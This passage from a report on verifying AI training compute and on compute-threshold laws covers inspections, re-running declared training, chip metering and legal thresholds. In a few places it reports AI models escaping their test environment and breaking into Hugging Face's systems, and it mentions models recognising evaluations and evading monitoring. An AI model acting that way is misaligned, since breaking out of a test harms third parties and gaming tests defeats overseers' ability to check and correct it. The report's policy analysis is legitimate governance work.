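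1. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect their saved copies.
2. For each copy, the developer shows which recorded run it came from.
3. The inspectors start from a checkpoint in that record and repeat a short stretch of the training.
4. They compare the result with what the chip saved.

The chips' copies of the parameters in their memory keep the developer from inventing a harmless record for a forbidden run, because the record has to lead to those same parameters. When inspectors rerun the recorded training, their result will rarely match the developer's to the last digit, since small rounding differences build up, so they have to decide how large a difference to accept. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might exploit this tolerance to pass off results it never computed, and that researchers still need better tests for such forgeries.

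Sampling also reduces the computing needed to check a run by repeating it. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 stretches, and 50 of them didn't happen as declared. If inspectors repeat 60 at random, they have a 95% chance of including at least one false stretch. But repeating 6% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would still occupy about 1,700 H100s for 100 days, so the inspectors would need a sizable cluster of their own.

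*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a working system for checking smaller jobs, in which a customer pays another company to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further). The software divides the model into blocks of layers and records what passes between them. The customer receives only hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the records. The customer can later pick any block and training step, and a protected part of the company's hardware repeats that computation and compares the results.

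Network traffic could provide independent evidence, because chips that train together have to exchange data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that passes through a cluster's network, which inspectors could later compare with the declared work. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the fastest networking hardware to cover every connection between chips, according to Baker and colleagues. Simpler devices could monitor only part of the traffic.

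### What works now and what it reveals

The methods that answer the third question best are also the furthest from use, and they require the most access to a developer's secrets.

| Method | Readiness | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | In use | Location and approximate size |
| Grid data | Utilities use similar methods; access raises legal questions | Power use of many unrelated customers |
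| Power meter at a data center | Suitable meters exist; untested on a large cluster | When training happens and how long a step takes |
| Chip telemetry | Usable by cloud companies; needs tamper-proof reporting for other owners | How busy each chip is, but no parameters or data |
| Chip register and inspections | Possible within a year, given political agreement | Size and location of each fleet |
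| Location checks by signal delay | Two to four years, by a 2024 estimate | Approximate location |
| Cloud companies' records | In use for billing | Each customer's total computing use |
| Re-running declared work | Needs a cluster that both sides trust | Parameters, data and code, unless the cluster keeps them in |

Even the modest entries can be commercially sensitive. A competitor who knows the length of a training step and the number of chips has a clue to the model size and batch size. A customer's total computing use suggests how soon its next model may arrive.

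Re-running is much riskier for a developer, because anyone who obtains the parameters has the model. Baker and colleagues suggest using a cluster that the inspectors and the developer secure against each other. The inspectors supply and operate the machines, so they can trust the results. The developer controls the building's connections to the outside and checks that little more than "pass" or "fail" leaves the building. No such cluster exists for frontier models, and two rival states would find it hard to agree on every cable and component.

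Chips could in principle check training runs themselves. With confidential computing, a chip runs only a program that both sides have approved, keeps the data encrypted and signs the result. Nvidia and other companies already sell versions of this, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with Anthropic. But attackers have often broken such protections. Intel reported 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology alone. Owners can't repair most flaws in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

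Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough. Devices that sit next to existing chips could arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart expected a simple version to take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

Until then, inspectors would depend heavily on whistleblower programs and interviews, which need no new technology. A large run involves many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, not counting most of the people who build and maintain the data centers. A government could still limit a secret project to a small, loyal staff, and this will become easier as AI systems take over more of the research and engineering.

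## Laws and proposals that count training compute

Several governments use a compute threshold to decide which AI developers have special legal duties. The duties apply above a set amount of training compute, usually 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Lawmakers chose these figures when the most capable models also had the largest training runs. By late 2026 the link between capability and training-run size had weakened, and developers and their critics were arguing about lower thresholds and measures that don't depend on the size of a single run.

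### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the original case in detail. A regulator wants to identify potentially dangerous models early, but most evidence of danger appears only after training. A developer can calculate training compute in advance from the size of the model and the amount of text. For Llama 3 405B, the calculation is

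6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta could therefore know before the first training step that the model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP and stay below 10²⁶. A cloud company can also roughly check such a figure from its rental records, without seeing the model.

Large runs are also expensive, at about $140 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

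Compute also tracked capability, since a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, however, that specific abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped. A very large run was therefore a reason to look for unpredicted abilities.

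Heim and Koessler expected a compute threshold to be hard to evade, because a company that cut its compute to stay under it would get a weaker model. They still considered compute a crude guide to risk and wanted to use it only as a first filter. Exceeding the threshold would lead to notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards the developer needed.

The advice to count only pretraining is outdated. When it was given, later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and no more than about 14% in known large models. Reinforcement learning has since grown to nearly half of the compute in at least one leading model, by outside estimates. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a rule that counted only pretraining would put the model below 10²⁶.

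### Thresholds in law

| Rule | Training compute | Second test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | Tell the government about planned and current training; report on security and safety tests | President Biden signed it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Notify the European Commission; test the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | In force for these models since August 2025 |
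| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the full set of duties | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Applies to large developers | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

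The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) puts New York's maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. The Illinois law is the first by a state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The EU counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pretraining, which is more than Heim and Koessler recommended. California also counts training after pretraining. In the EU, a model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to pose systemic risk, so its developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk.

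The 2023 American order also required owners to report any computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The government would have learned about a cluster before its owner had decided what to train.

The revenue test protects small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. A company with no product yet and almost no revenue could train a frontier model with billions of dollars from investors. California's law would still require it to report critical incidents, but not to publish a safety framework.

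The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois may not last long in their present form, because two proposed federal laws would override them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the two proposals, the FRONTIER Act introduced in July and a draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Anthropic has promised to revise the override in its draft. The leaked version wouldn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

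### Identifying large cloud customers

A threshold works only if the government knows who is training, and cloud companies are an obvious source of that information. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that these companies check their largest customers, as banks check theirs, and report any that might be training frontier models.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who might train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finalized the rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on an order from January 2021.

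California nearly covered domestic customers as well. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify anyone who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 has no such requirement.

Export controls now partly serve this purpose for customers headquartered in China, but the government doesn't learn from them when an American or European startup begins a large training run.

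General customer checks would reveal little about the best-known developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent from a few large companies and are already known to train frontier models. The checks would be more useful for finding newcomers, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes only about 7 million H100-hours and costs about $14 million, and a customer could split it among several providers. The checks would also miss developers that own their chips.

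### Too many models, or too few

When most of these rules were new, experts worried that fixed thresholds would soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would pass 10²⁶ (90% ranges). They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year. A regulator able to examine ten models a year in depth would soon have a backlog.

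By late 2026 the opposite problem was more urgent, because a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss most of that year's Claude models. Other developers may use more compute, so the forecast for 10²⁶ may still come true, but it no longer shows how many dangerous models a regulator would have to examine.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had seen models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's law didn't apply. Wiener told Pho that replacing SB 1047 with a narrower law had been a mistake. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish blames the 10²⁶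 threshold for this gap in the law.

Experts disagree about whether the European rules applied. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the breach but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future, while Constantin doubts that the Act covered the model OpenAI blamed. The Act deals with models that a company puts on the European market, but developers often use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't settle whether the Act covers models during that period.

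After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in its *Advanced AI Framework*. To be covered, a developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded companies without revenue, to which California's full duties do not apply. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

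Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than it would most competitors, because he thinks Anthropic's training is more efficient.

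Even with a lower threshold, the Hugging Face breach might not have been reportable. Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that starts during an evaluation and hurts nobody might not qualify.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objects that the new threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is far too low. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that Anthropic's draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times that. He also argues that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller competitors.

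Sacks is right that a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would, on its own, cover many companies. A run of that size costs $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price is falling. But the spending and revenue tests in Anthropic's framework would exempt nearly all startups, as long as the bill keeps those tests. Some companies may use the 10²⁷ FLOP that Sacks cites, but Anthropic's disclosure four days after he repeated his objection indicates that a developer can reach the frontier with less than a tenth of that.

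The financial limits in Anthropic's proposal could let the developers closest behind the frontier escape the rules for frontier models. MiniMax and Z.ai were far below both limits in 2025, so the proposal wouldn't have covered them even if they had trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

The lower threshold would also go out of date. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers need about 15 months to cut the compute for a given capability by a factor of ten. At the 1.9-fold rate measured in small models, they would need about three and a half years. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would restore roughly the coverage lawmakers intended, but someone would have to keep adjusting it.

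### Thresholds that move

It is unclear whether a threshold should be raised or lowered. Better methods are a reason to lower it, because the same compute produces a more capable model. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, and as computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers developers with little money to spend on compliance.

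A legislature could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as that run. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 newly covered models each year from 2025 to 2028, which one agency could manage.

However, a model doesn't become safer because another company trains a larger one. With the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would set it at about 5 × 10²⁵. If a competitor then trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and most of the 2026 Claude models would be exempt regardless of their capabilities. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

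### Testing capabilities directly

Instead of counting compute, a law could apply to any model that shows dangerous abilities in testing, such as breaking into a protected network. This would cover a small model that learned from a larger one through distillation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists distillation, synthetic data and later training for reasoning as methods that a simple count of training compute often misses. The EU's broader count still misses some of this compute, because it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data but not the compute used to train the model that generated it.

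The drawback is that a regulator can't test a model until it exists, and the developer may already be using it by the time the tests are done. Testing every new model would also burden thousands of small developers. Heim and Koessler therefore preferred using compute to choose which models to test. Anthropic's framework takes a similar approach but leaves room for a capability threshold later, when dangerous models might need less compute.

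A model's good behavior in a test is also weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere if the model recognizes the test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of being evaluated as their pretraining improves.

### Limits on pretraining loss

In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, this expectation is part of an argument for a different measure: how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For a text of n tokens, the measure is

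log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the same as pretraining loss, and lower is better. GPT-4o's figure of 0.904 on OpenAI's private code means that it gave the right token a typical probability of about 40% (a geometric average). At 0.69, the probability would be 50%.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. That milestone might be a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written chain of thought. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the plan at length.

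A limit based on pretraining loss would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, because it measures the result of pretraining rather than the compute used. It could also take effect soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss has recently fallen by 0.156 a year, compared with 0.022 before February 2026. At the new rate, loss would fall by 0.1 in about eight months instead of four and a half years.

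Loss per token is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. A company that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens would report a loss per token of 0.70, and one that splits it into 1,700 would report 0.54. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. The companies would also have to use the same test text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare.

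Cheating is a harder problem. Since the limit forbids a loss that is too low, a company would cheat by making its model look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and try to bring out hidden abilities with extra training.

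The limit also doesn't account for anything after pretraining. In a reply published on December 4, Kaplan shared Anthropic's loss curve and argued that loss doesn't show gains from reinforcement learning, that a company can change its measured loss through its training setup or test format, and that a limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous (summarized in oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

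Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still support a loss limit because it would slow progress somewhat and establish a standard that companies could extend. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of the danger than loss does but are harder to turn into a single limit.

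### Disclosure of all computing

Most of a frontier developer's research computing goes to work other than final training runs, and all the measures so far look at individual models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies account for their entire fleets:

1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, chip type and user.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by purpose.
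3. It publishes the share of computing that goes to each purpose, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

In Larsen and Dean's example, research that makes models more capable uses 64% of the compute, serving customers uses 19%, safety research and similar work use 4%, monitoring for misuse uses 4%, and 7% is idle. Once the public could trust such figures, companies or governments could cap the share used for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, by about a year. They aren't very confident in the details of the plan.

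A drop from 64% to 15% would cut a company's computing for such research by a factor of about 4.3. If its fleet grew threefold a year, as OpenAI's power capacity did in 2025, its computing for this research would return to the old amount after about 16 months. The cap would slow research much less over time if fleets kept growing. Better methods would also let the company learn more from each chip-hour.

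The disclosures would cover experiments, reinforcement learning and models that a company never releases. A per-model threshold doesn't handle any of these well. The weak point is sorting the jobs, because a safety experiment can also make a model more capable. A company might also leave some chips out of the log, so the auditor would need a separate count of the company's chips.

Secrecy could limit what outsiders learn, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access but removed from the report most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it could help competitors. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access similar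 to its own risk teams', and check the measurements it publishes. Companies may be more willing to publish shares of computing, which reveal less than research results do.

### What happens if computing spreads

The measures differ most in how they treat unusual cases:

| Case | Threshold of 10²⁶ | Anthropic's 10²⁵ proposal | Loss limit | Capability tests | Disclosure of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
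| A leading company trains a frontier model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Missed | Covered | Covered if the loss is low enough | Covered | Covered |
| It then improves the model only by reinforcement learning | Covered if the total passes 10²⁶ | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| It finds better methods through thousands of small experiments | Missed | Partly covered by its risk reports | Missed | Missed until a model uses them | Covered |
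| A small company trains on a leader's answers with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Missed | Missed | Probably missed | Covered if someone tests the model | Missed unless the company takes part |

Only capability tests might help much in the last case, and someone would first have to find the model. The other measures rely on large developers being few and easy to identify. Disclosure depends on this most directly, because auditors can examine every chip-hour at five companies but not at five thousand. A loss limit works only if every capable developer accepts it, which is easier to achieve when there are few.

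The low-compute Claude models make this a pressing problem for international agreements too. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN argues that if frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to do so, or may soon be.

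Slow improvement in single chips has helped regulators who use compute thresholds. If clock rates had kept rising, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 170 chips for 100 days. Thousands of companies and universities could own that many, so a threshold at that level would no longer apply to only a small group of developers.
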